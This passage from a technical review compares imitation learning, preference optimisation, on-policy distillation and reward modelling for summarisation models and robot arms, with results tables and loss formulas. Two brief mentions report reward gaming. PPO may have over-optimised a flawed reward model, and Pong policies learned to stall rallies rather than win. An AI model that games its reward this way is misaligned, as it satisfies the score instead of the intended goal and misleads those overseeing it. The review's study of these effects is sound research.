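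Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap on tasks that need longer planning, such as real-world robotics. A larger gap in robotics would be hard to interpret, because a robot's own runs also supply information about the physical world that no set of old comparisons contains.

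## Imitation with an equal budget or with the model's own samples

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to pay labellers to write demonstrations for as many hours as labellers spent comparing summaries, so they did not test imitation with an equal budget. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a cheaper version of that test in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the total number of training examples, between 100 and 20,000, and split it between demonstrations and preference pairs in five proportions, from all demonstrations to all pairs. Runs that used both did imitation training first and DPO second. The more than 1,000 runs covered Reddit summaries, helpful answers, instruction following and school mathematics. The main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged their summaries against human-written ones on 500 posts.

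With fewer than about 1,000 examples, imitation alone did best. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and preference pairs did best, and the best mixtures tended to contain more pairs than demonstrations. On summaries, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). The larger set had more of both, so its extra 13,750 demonstrations did not help and may have hurt.

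The demonstrations, however, were again Reddit users' hasty summaries, while the pairs were the carefully labelled comparisons from 2020. The two sets had the same number of examples, but less care went into the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well imitation could do with 15,000 excellent summaries.

Preference training without any demonstrations did badly. DPO applied directly to raw language models barely helped the smaller ones on any task. Larger models learned to summarise given enough pairs, but improved only modestly at mathematics. The raw model often answered a maths question with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalises moving far from that starting policy. Even 10,000 pairs did not teach it the required step-by-step format. Using under a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO fixed this and improved school mathematics results by 15% to 20%. The general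 pattern was similar with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a preference method that needs only a good or bad label for each output instead of a pair.

All this assumes that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison. For human annotation, they cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They also tried price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 on mathematics and instruction following. Beyond small budgets, imitation was better value only when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

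### Feedback from a model

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, equalized the dollar budget instead of the number of examples, but compared two sources of preferences. A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, and a machine-made pair cost about two cents. To make each machine-made pair, one model wrote a text and two summaries of it, and a larger model voted 32 times on which summary was better. A budget of $100 therefore bought 76 human-labelled pairs or about 5,150 machine-made ones. Every run first trained the model to imitate the preferred summaries and then applied DPO to the pairs.

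Machine-made pairs gave better summaries at every budget. With Llama 3.1, they reached a best win rate of 72% against the reference summaries, compared with 59% for $13,000 worth of human pairs. Qwen 2.5 won 41% of comparisons before any training, fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and needed about 6,000 human pairs to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill the model already has.

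A language model judged these comparisons, and it may favour the style of other language models. However, it agreed with two human annotators on 78% and 66% of 50 summary comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other on 60%. The summaries in the human pairs came from Reddit users and models from 2020, which was a separate disadvantage. Every run began by imitating the preferred summaries, so some of the gap may come from better writing rather than better judgements.

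Their accounts also show how much prices can vary. Judging the machine-made summaries cost $2,112, while generating them and the texts they summarise cost less than $13. At those prices, demonstrations are cheaper than preferences, which reverses the usual argument for preferences. But an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, and a student model that imitated it would not become much better than that model.

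Song and colleagues also compared several ways of training their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, most of them using the same detailed ratings from the 70-billion-parameter judge. The scores are automatic, which gives DPO some advantage:

| Further training | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that convey a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Imitating human references | 77.4% | 49.6% | 66.6% |
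| Imitating the best-rated summaries | 89.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| KTO | 80.9% | 59.3% | 78.8% |
| PPO | 84.2% | 55.8% | 42.6% |

Averaged over the three measures, DPO gained 10.3 points, KTO 9.8 and imitation of the best-rated summaries 4.0. The average makes KTO look better than it was, because a large gain in conciseness offset a loss in truthfulness. Three more imitation runs each used the summaries that scored highest on a single measure, and none had a better average than imitating the summaries rated best overall.

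DPO ran for 6,000 steps and imitation for 3,000, so their budgets were not equal. A smaller DPO run, with 13,000 pairs and 3,000 steps, gives a closer comparison. It still gained 7.5 points, nearly twice as much as imitating the best summary of each of roughly 14,000 documents, though each DPO pair also contains a second summary.

PPO did worse on every measure. Song and colleagues blame its reward model, whose scores correlated at only 0.78 with the larger judge's, while DPO learned directly from the larger judge's ratings. PPO also ran for 30,000 steps, long enough that over-optimisation against a flawed reward model could explain the result just as well as a weakness in PPO itself.

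### A teacher for every token

Another handicap of ordinary imitation is that the model practises only on other people's prefixes. *On-policy distillation* removes it and keeps a per-step loss. The model in training, called the student, writes a summary. A stronger model, the teacher, then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, taking the student's text so far as given. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed the method from DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. In its basic form, the loss is

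$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Each update treats the sampled text as fixed, so it changes the student's prediction at each position without accounting for how those changes affect the text the student would generate.

Using the teacher's probabilities also largely solves the synonym problem. Suppose the teacher writes "angry" and "mad" equally often but always writes "Maria". A student that splits evenly between "angry" and "mad" has no loss on that token, while one that splits evenly between "Maria" and "Laura" has a loss of 0.69. With a single written demonstration, both had a loss of 0.69. A student that writes "mad" 70% of the time and "angry" 30% has a loss of 0.09, compared with 1.20 when the single demonstration used "angry".

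This benefit does not depend on who wrote the text, so testing whether the student's own prefixes matter requires comparing on-policy distillation with *supervised distillation*, where the teacher gives its probabilities on a fixed set of texts.

Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher on the student's own samples, using XSum's BBC articles. The teacher had 3 billion parameters, the students had 77 to 800 million, and all had already been trained on the dataset's summaries. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation improved summaries 2.1 times as much as the usual forms of distillation. For the smallest student, on-policy distillation with 5% of the articles and none of their reference summaries beat supervised distillation on the full dataset.

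The gains are in ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with its reference, and XSum's references are unreliable. So the gains show that the students' outputs came closer to the references, which is weaker than showing that readers would prefer the summaries.

### How much the student's own text matters

*Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain on summaries of everyday dialogues. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of summaries. The student's win rate was 54.0% after imitation, 54.3% after supervised distillation and 54.3% after on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text. The teacher's win rate was 65.0%.

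Jang and colleagues think the teacher's targets were too far from the student's own predictions early in training. They raise the student's probability for each token to a power that shrinks to zero during training, multiply it by the teacher's probability, and normalize the results. If the teacher gives "Maria" 90% and the student gives it 1%, a power of 0.5 sets the first target at about 47%. This raised the win rate to 56.5%, closing less than a quarter of the gap between the imitation-trained student and the teacher.

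They attribute the difficulty to gradients that explode when the student gives a good token almost no probability. This may not be the cause. A derivation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that the gradient of this loss on each token's raw score is the difference between the two models' probabilities, which can never exceed 1.

In the best-controlled test of whether it matters who writes the training text, Piskorz and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, varying the writer while holding the rest of the setup fixed. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own text and 73% with the teacher's. With the loss above, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the text. With the KL divergence reversed, so that it averages over the student's probabilities instead of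 the teacher's, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%, and the student's own text worked better. Under both losses, the student's text also helped on versions of the arithmetic task harder than those in training.

These results come from reasoning problems rather than summaries, but they agree with the measurements of exposure bias, which found little harm over short texts. Training on prefixes the model did not write is therefore unlikely to be the main problem with imitation in summarisation.

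*DistiLLM-2* (2025) also made a small direct comparison between on-policy distillation and DPO, which trains on preferences. It trained GPT-2 to follow instructions and scored it by ROUGE-L. When the student's samples came in large batches, distillation scored 23.21 and DPO 23.42. On fixed data, they scored 22.89 and 22.78. These differences are too small to favour either method.

### Copying what reinforcement learning found

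A per-step loss can in principle do everything the preference objective does, if the teacher is good enough. Let $\pi^*$ be the exact solution of the penalised objective, the policy that reweights the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

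The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$. By the chain rule, that divergence is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

With $\pi^*$ as the teacher, maximising a reward for whole summaries is the same as minimising a per-token loss, summed over the student's own text. The teacher's preference for opening with "My sister" over "A relative" already reflects which opening more often leads to the right name. Piskorz and colleagues note that practical training ignores how an update changes future samples, so it does not follow the exact gradient of this loss. A student that matches the teacher everywhere still minimises both the exact loss and the version used in practice.

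Thinking Machines Lab tested this idea in *On-Policy Distillation*. The lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, although its loss at each token ignored everything that came later.

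The same article cites results from Qwen's developers on a mathematics competition. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Distillation saves this much computing only if the teacher already exists. In the experiment with the fresh copy, the reinforcement learning had to be run first, so distillation saved nothing overall. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for a good strategy, which is quick to copy once found.

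The student's own samples are not enough without the teacher's corrections. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on its own outputs. The training updates from a model's own samples cancel out only on average, and errors from individual batches can accumulate.

### The limits of a teacher

On-policy distillation needs a teacher model that is better at the task than the student and can supply probabilities for the student's text. A person can choose between two summaries but cannot give a probability for every possible next token. A model that scores higher than the student is not always a useful teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must offer abilities the student has not already encountered in training.

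The loss is also lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that distillation alone might not make summaries more factual, because large models also hallucinate. They therefore added a reward from a separate model that checked whether the article supported the summary. A 250-million-parameter student trained this way wrote more factually consistent summaries than its teacher, which was twelve times larger. Giving more weight to distillation raised ROUGE-2 but reduced the gain in factual consistency.

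## Robot trials of preference losses against imitation

On-policy distillation needs a stronger model as a teacher, and most robot tasks don't have one. Labs usually have a human operator who can take over when a run is about to go wrong. Imitation training can use the operator's corrections, as DAgger does. A preference loss can also use what the robot did just before the operator stepped in, as an example of what to avoid. Both methods train on off-course situations that are missing from expert runs. Without that data, errors can grow exponentially. Several groups have now compared preference losses with imitation on real robot arms.

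### Scoring a robot's actions

When a policy outputs tokens, the DPO loss carries over almost unchanged. In GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues applied it to the log ratio of a whole run $\tau$, summed over the actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The physics cancels, because it is the same under both policies.

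The loss raises the probability of every action in the preferred run and lowers the probability of every action in the rejected run, all with equal weight. If two runs approach a mug in the same way and one then drops it, the loss lowers the probability of the failed run's approach, even though that approach was good. Raising the probability of the other run's approach offsets most of this but not all, because the camera images are never identical. When two summaries of the same post share an opening, the effects on that opening cancel exactly.

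The gradient weight also shrinks for every step at once. With $\beta = 1$, it is $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the two runs' sums. If each of 60 steps adds 0.1 to the gap, the gap reaches 6 and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0025. By then, the probability of the better action relative to the worse one at the moment the mug slipped has risen by only about 10%.

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with tokens, a mismatch between token probability and the error in the movement. Suppose a failed movement falls in bin 120 of 256. A preference loss can make token 120 unlikely by moving all its probability to token 121, which is practically the same movement, so the robot still fails. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the policy's predicted tokens back into a movement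 and measure its distance from the recorded one. Training then gives more weight to correct actions that the policy is still far from and to failed actions that it is still close to.

Policies that use flow matching output continuous numbers and have no token probabilities to add up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, use the training error as a stand-in. They mix an action $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $u$, and measure how badly the network $v$ predicts the direction from the noise to the action:

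$$\ell(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\epsilon}\big\|v(a_u,u\mid s)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2, \qquad a_u=(1-u)\,\epsilon+u\,a$$

$$r(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)-\ell(s,a)\big)$$

The score $r$ is positive if the current policy fits the action better than the reference policy does. It replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss.

This is only a proxy for likelihood, and in Cowling's robot trials the same kind of error rose on held-out demonstrations while the policy's actions got no worse. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) avoids the proxy for diffusion policies. Such a policy draws a random result at each denoising step from a normal distribution with a known formula, so the method can add up exact log ratios over the steps, but it has to record the whole chain of half-finished actions.

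### Two actions from one situation

DPO needs two outputs for the same prompt. A language model can answer the same prompt many times, but a robot that has knocked over a container cannot return to the moment before. Zhang and colleagues paired runs with the same starting position, which is easy in a simulator. On a real table, someone has to put everything back between runs. Even from the same starting position, the two runs diverge after the first few movements.

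Xia and colleagues consider such pairs infeasible in practice, so they adapt KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each action. They label demonstrations, corrections and most of the robot's own actions as good, and the ten actions before each human takeover as bad. Ten actions take half a second at the rate of their real-robot demonstrations, which is 20 actions per second. The cutoff is a guess, since a fault may begin earlier or some of the ten actions may have been fine.

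Wu and colleagues get real pairs by rewinding the robot:

1. The operator watches the policy run and stops it when it is about to fail.
2. The robot moves back to where it was just before the mistake began. The operator chooses how far back. The abandoned stretch becomes the rejected half of the pair.
3. The operator's headset displays the camera image from that earlier moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
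4. The operator steers the robot through the right movement, which becomes the preferred half.

This gives two continuations from nearly the same situation, but they match only at the start. To compare actions later on the failed path, Wu and colleagues construct a correction from each point by finding the nearest point on the operator's path and drawing a smooth curve that joins the operator's path a little further on. The policy plans one second at a time, and the curve takes up the first 70% of that second. The robot never executes these corrections. A curve could pass through an obstacle, so the method leaves out the end of the failed path, where collisions are most likely.

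*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) skips the rewinding. When the operator takes over, the system records what the robot saw and lets the operator finish. Later, the policy is given the same recorded view, and the actions it would have taken are sampled. The operator's first ten actions after taking over are the preferred half of the pair, and the sampled actions are the rejected half. This is much less work than rewinding, but the robot never carries out the rejected actions, so no one sees whether they would have failed. The operator could also watch and adjust during those ten actions, while the policy planned all of its actions from the recorded view.

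### Early trials

GRAPE (2024) was the first of these methods. It scored runs automatically using cost functions, such as the distance between the gripper and an object, that a language model wrote for each stage of a task. Zhang and colleagues paired the highest-scoring runs with the lowest-scoring ones, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with new runs.

Over 30 tasks on a real robot, the resulting policy succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO on preferences defined at each step and 32.3% for imitation. These rates match 151, 118 and 97 successes in 300 attempts per method, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

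The comparison with imitation is not a fair test of the loss, though, because the preference-trained policy learned from its own rollouts while the imitation-trained policy had only the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a policy that imitated its own best-scoring runs, which would have shown how much the extra data helped.

In simulation, the ranking did matter. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave an average success rate of 34.6%, compared with 43.1% for the full score. Changing the cost terms also changed the robot's behaviour. A version that penalised collisions more heavily collided in 30% of real runs, compared with 53% for the imitation-trained policy.

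Xia and colleagues trained an imitation baseline, DAgger, on the same corrections as their own method, a distance-weighted version of KTO. With OpenVLA on four simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time, DAgger 39.0%, plain KTO 43.5% and the distance-weighted version 48.0%. DPO did worst, at 37.0%, but its rejected actions were the policy's predictions with random noise added rather than real mistakes.

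They also trained a real arm to fit a square piece onto a peg, using 100 demonstrations and 20 runs with corrections:

| Training | Familiar setting | Average of three changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 65% | 20% |
| DAgger | 65% | 15% |
| Whole-run preferences | 75% | 35% |
| Distance-weighted labels | 85% | 47% |

The changes were a new position, a new tablecloth and a new colour for the peg. With 20 attempts per setting, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, but the gap between DAgger and the last row is clear.

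Oddly, imitation gained nothing from the corrections. One possible cause is that the imitation training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, while the preference methods did. Training on 20 simulated runs in altered scenes and 20 old demonstrations lowered DAgger's success on the original tasks from 39.3% to 30.7%, while success with the paper's method rose to 45.3%. An imitation loss could include the same penalty, so part of the advantage may not come from using preferences.

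### Four tasks for two arms

The FlowPRO trials used stronger imitation baselines and many more attempts. A two-armed robot had to fit cosmetics containers into a holder, cap a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip held by its other arm, and put a pen in a soft pencil case, unzipping it first and zipping it up afterwards. Wu and colleagues started from two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, and trained each on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task. Three rounds of corrections followed, totaling 90 to 161 pairs per task.

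They trained every method with three random seeds and ran each resulting policy 100 times:

| Use of the corrections | Success, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 80–88% | 84.1% |
| DAgger with better batch weighting | 85–93% | 89.3% |
| Whole-run preferences | 87–95% | 91.3% |
| Good or bad label as an extra input (π*0.6) | 88–94% | 91.5% |
| FlowPRO | 92–99% | 96.0% |

FlowPRO came first in all eight combinations of task and starting model. It was also faster. With π0.5 as the starting model, it packed the containers in 17 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the better-weighted DAgger.

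Ordinary DAgger adds the corrections to a much larger set of demonstrations. In the first round of the container task, 40 short corrections joined 773 full demonstrations. The better-weighted version draws 70% to 80% of each training batch from the newest corrections. That change alone raised the average by 5.1 points, more than 40% of FlowPRO's lead over ordinary DAgger, without using preferences. If FlowPRO had been compared only with ordinary DAgger, its whole lead would have seemed to come from the preference loss.

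The remaining 6.8 points, a drop in the failure rate from 10.8% to 4.0%, are better evidence for the preference loss. According to the paper's formula, the better-weighted DAgger also learned from the invented recoveries, so it mainly lacked the rejected actions and the loss that uses them.

Wu and colleagues then tested the parts of FlowPRO's loss on the container task, after a single round of corrections. The loss combines the DPO comparison, a limit on how far the scores may move, and ordinary imitation of the preferred actions.

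| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 94% | 91% |
| Comparison and limit, no imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| Comparison and imitation, no limit | 87% | 70% |
| Comparison only (plain DPO) | 13% | 5% |

In familiar positions, the full loss beat imitation by four points, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts each. In positions the demonstrations never covered, it led by 16 points, which is about three standard errors. The failures therefore helped mostly in unfamiliar positions.

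Imitation plus DPO without the limit scored slightly below imitation alone in both settings. Showing the policy bad actions is evidently not enough to improve it, and one popular way of doing so risks making it worse.

### When both actions become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two outputs, so a summariser can drift into gibberish without raising it. The loss can even fall while the right output becomes less likely. Suppose a policy that outputs tokens initially gives the right and wrong actions a probability of 20% each. With $\beta = 1$, moving to 2% and 0.02% lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.01, as would moving to 90% and 0.9%.

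Flow matching makes it especially easy for training to widen the gap between the two actions' scores by increasing the error on the wrong action. The error on an action cannot go below zero, but it can rise without limit. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3.5. If the reference policy has an error of 1 on both actions, the right action's score can rise to 1.75 at most, while the wrong action's score can fall without limit. The two actions belong to the same situation and often look alike, so changes to the network that increase the error on one will tend to increase it on the other.

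To prevent this, FlowPRO adds a term for each action that is smallest when its score is zero:

$$L_{\mathrm{limit}} = -\frac12\sum_{a\in\{a_w,a_l\}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(s,a)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-r(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here are three policies under the two losses, before any imitation term:

| Policy | Error on right action | Error on wrong action | DPO loss | DPO loss plus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
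| Reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Both spoiled | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0.005 | 6.16 |
| Modest improvement | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.20 | 1.73 |

The spoiled policy scores by far the best of the three under DPO, but by far the worst with the limit. The last row shows the minimum of the combined loss.

In the plain DPO run on the container task, the right action's score fell to around −100, though it stayed above the wrong action's score throughout. At that score, the policy's error on the right action is about 57 higher than the reference policy's. When Wu and colleagues added imitation, the right action's score stayed up, but the wrong action's score still kept falling, and the policy's movements got worse.

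The collapse is not inevitable. Xia and colleagues saw nothing this extreme when they used DPO on tokens, and GRAPE's whole-run version improved on imitation. But the DPO loss can fall whether or not the collapse has happened, so whoever trains the policy has to track the preferred action's score separately.

### Whole runs or single moments

The trials had different results on whether it is better to compare whole runs or smaller parts of them. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing whole runs worked better than comparing single steps, by 11 points on the real robot, and suggest that step-by-step comparison picks up low-level noise. Wu and colleagues found that comparing single moments worked better than comparing whole runs, by three to seven points in every combination of task and model. Their whole-run baseline also used FlowPRO's loss, including the limit, so the weakness of plain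 DPO cannot explain its lower scores.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the step labels are made. In FlowPRO, an operator demonstrated a better action from almost the same situation, so each label judges the action taken at that moment. Without such corrections, a trainer has to infer the step labels from the outcome. Vatsa and colleagues assume that every action in a preferred run is probably better than the matching action in the other run. If two runs approach a mug identically, that assumption produces dozens of meaningless labels before the first useful one. Summing over the whole run at least lets some of these cancel.

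FlowPRO's comparison also gave the single-moment loss some advantage. Whole runs take up so much memory that Wu and colleagues had to train the whole-run loss on a sample of each run's states, and that loss cannot use the invented recoveries. The difference of three to seven points therefore reflects both finer comparison and richer data.

Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, propose something in between. They argue that sentences can often change places without harm, whereas a robot has to reach, grasp, carry and place in that order. (This undersells language a little, since a summary's opening also constrains what can follow.) Their method cuts runs into such stages and compares two runs at a stage only if both completed the one before. A failed grasp then doesn't count against a good reach. They tested it on two sets of simulated tasks:

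| Model and tasks | Imitation | Whole-run preferences | Stage-by-stage preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

On both sets, π0.5 performed worse after training on whole-run preferences than after imitation. Xia and colleagues found the same with another model, where whole-run preference training cut success from 68% to 48% on one task and from 64% to 52% on another. GRAPE's advantage over imitation does not seem to carry over reliably to newer models.

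About two thirds of the 7.7-point gain from stages in the first row came from one task, stacking a green cube on a yellow one, where placing is the hard part. Finding the stages is also easier in a simulator, which provides the exact position of each object and the moment it leaves the table. A real robot would have to estimate these from camera images. All these gains are small compared with the gain from trial and error with PPO, which raised OpenVLA to 92.5% on the first set of tasks.

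### Guiding a policy without retraining it

PreferenceFlow leaves the policy alone. Tang and colleagues train a separate preference model $F$ on the operator's actions and the policy's resampled ones, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. While the policy turns noise into an action, the preference model nudges every step:

$$a \leftarrow a + \delta\,\big(v(a,u\mid s)+\lambda\,\nabla F(s,\hat a)\big)$$

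Here $\delta$ is the step size, $\hat a$ is the policy's current estimate of the finished action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the nudge. With $\lambda = 0$ the robot follows its original policy.

The trials used one arm and four connectors: Ethernet, USB, SATA and a charger. For each connector, the researchers trained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations and collected 50 runs with interventions. The original policy succeeded in 69% of 200 attempts. Imitating the interventions raised the success rate to 84.5%, and guidance from the preference model raised it to 90.5%.

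Imitation therefore accounts for most of the possible improvement again, and a lead of 12 successes in 200 attempts is less than two standard errors. The imitation baseline also trained only on the stretches where the operator was in control. Adding the original demonstrations, which the preference model did use, might have improved it.

Tang and colleagues add two penalties to the preference loss, one that caps the size of the nudge and one that keeps it near zero around demonstrated actions. Without either penalty, they could not run the robot safely enough at the nudge's normal strength to measure success. When they weakened the nudge until the robot was stable, it succeeded 69% of the time, the same rate as with no guidance. As in FlowPRO, the preference loss helped only when it was tied to behaviour known to work.

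A simpler use of the preference model did just as well, with 92% success. The policy proposed five actions at each decision, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. Because the robot could only take actions the policy proposed, this method avoided the problem the penalties were meant to solve.

The preference model could also learn to recognise how people move rather than which actions are better, because every preferred action in its training data came from a person and every rejected one from the robot. Tang and colleagues score each of the ten actions separately, partly to make this harder. When they gave the model all ten together, the success rate fell to 77%. They suspect it had learned the operator's style, but did not test this.

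### Wrong labels

Tired operators and disagreeing raters can produce wrong labels, and DPO is sensitive to them. If the policy favours the better of two actions by a gap of 10 and a rater marks the other one by mistake, DPO's loss on that pair is 10, and the pair gets nearly the maximum possible weight in the gradient. This weight increases as the policy favours the better action more strongly.

Vatsa and colleagues remove the logarithm, so each comparison contributes $\sigma(\text{gap})$, a number between 0 and 1. Training only requires the total to reach the share of labels expected to be right. In the example, the mistaken label contributes 0.00005 and has almost no effect on training. The drawback is that a correct label also has almost no effect if the policy confidently disagrees with it.

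They tested this in simulation by flipping some of the labels at random. In one task a robot could pass some obstacles on either side, and the preferred runs went left. The policy did so 20% of the time at first. The table gives the share of runs that took the preferred route after training:

| Method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 69% | 70% | 71% |
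| IPO | 63% | 47% | 58% |
| SimPO | 43% | 9% | 21% |

The other three are variants of DPO. CPO, which includes an imitation term, is as steady as RoDiF, but at a lower level. On a harder task, sorting blocks by colour, RoDiF improved from 23% to only 38% with clean labels, and to 33% when 30% of the labels were flipped.

Real labeling mistakes are likely to be harder to handle than the simulated ones. Vatsa and colleagues paired every preferred run with every rejected one and then flipped individual pairs, so most pairs containing a given run were still labeled correctly. A person who misjudged a run would mislabel all its pairs. On the obstacle task, the researchers also adjusted the method to the share of labels they had flipped, which nobody would know in practice.

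In a real-robot experiment, Tang and colleagues trained their preference model with randomly reversed labels. The success rate fell to 63.5%, 5.5 percentage points below that of the policy with no guidance.

### Preferences about style

A person may also want a robot that already succeeds to work differently. In *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm had learned from 100 demonstrations to put a cube on a plate, lifting it about 10.7 cm on the way. The researchers wanted it to take a higher path that would clear an obstacle. In each round the robot made 50 runs. The preferred 40% served as examples of the desired behavior, and all successful runs so far served as a background. After three rounds the robot lifted the cube 19.8 cm, though no one had demonstrated the higher path. Its success rate stayed above 90% for most of the training.

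Plain imitation of the preferred runs would have moved more slowly. Suppose that 10% of runs take a high path and all of them are among the chosen 40%. High paths then make up 25% of the chosen runs, and a policy that imitates those runs takes the high path 25% of the time. Rho and colleagues exaggerate the difference between the chosen runs and the background. In the idealised version, the new probability of a run is proportional to

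$$p(\tau)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{chosen}}(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

With $w = 1$, this is plain imitation. With $w = 2$, the high path's share rises to 50% in one round, and the next round starts from that share.

In simulation, they gave several methods the same number of preference labels and collected new runs to judge in every round. On two of the three tasks, their method changed the robot's behaviour more than repeated imitation or DPO did. On the third, a method that trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning changed the behaviour more than theirs did and had a higher success rate, but it used about twice as many runs on the robot.

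## Robot trials of ratings, rewards and trial and error

Preference losses need pairs of runs, and collecting a good pair on a real robot takes work. For example, an operator may rewind the arm and put the objects back between runs. A score needs only one run and also allows reinforcement learning with methods such as PPO. It can come from a person, a program or a reward model.

### From clips and curves to rewards

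Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons to train a reward model that scores every moment of a run. The Bradley-Terry formula compares the total scores for two clips, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the scores as rewards. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained with the tasks' true scoring rules. A one-legged robot learned backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compared whole groups of runs at once. This produced 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes and taught the same kind of robot a double backflip.

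A reward model trained to predict each clip's total score did much worse on the robot tasks than one trained on comparisons, even when a program supplied the exact totals. The totals were harder to learn from, probably because they varied so much in size.

The judging also had to continue while the policy learned. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, policies found strange ways to score well. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but never to win any, which led to very long rallies.

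Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, applied human ratings to a real arm. People watched a recorded run and drew a curve showing how close the robot was to its goal, from 0 to 1. They agreed well on which moments were better but used different scales, so the reward model learned mainly from the order. Whenever the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another in the same run, the loss was

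$$\max\big\{0,\; 0.1-(r_{\mathrm{better}}-r_{\mathrm{worse}})\big\}$$

Suppose one person draws a curve that gives 0.3 to closing the gripper on a block and 0.7 to lifting it, while another person's curve gives them 0.2 and 0.5. From either curve, the model learns that lifting should score at least 0.1 more than closing. If the model scores closing at 0.50 and lifting at 0.55, the gap is 0.05 too small, so the loss is 0.05. Another term in the loss trains the model to recognize which moments count as success.

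The reward model then scored about 190 hours of stored recordings, including other tasks and random movements. A second network learned from the scored recordings to estimate how much reward would follow each possible action, and the policy learned to choose actions with high estimates. With familiar objects, the policy lifted a block in 8 of 10 attempts and stacked one block on another in 6 of 10. Policies trained only on recordings of the task being tested failed all 10 attempts at each task.

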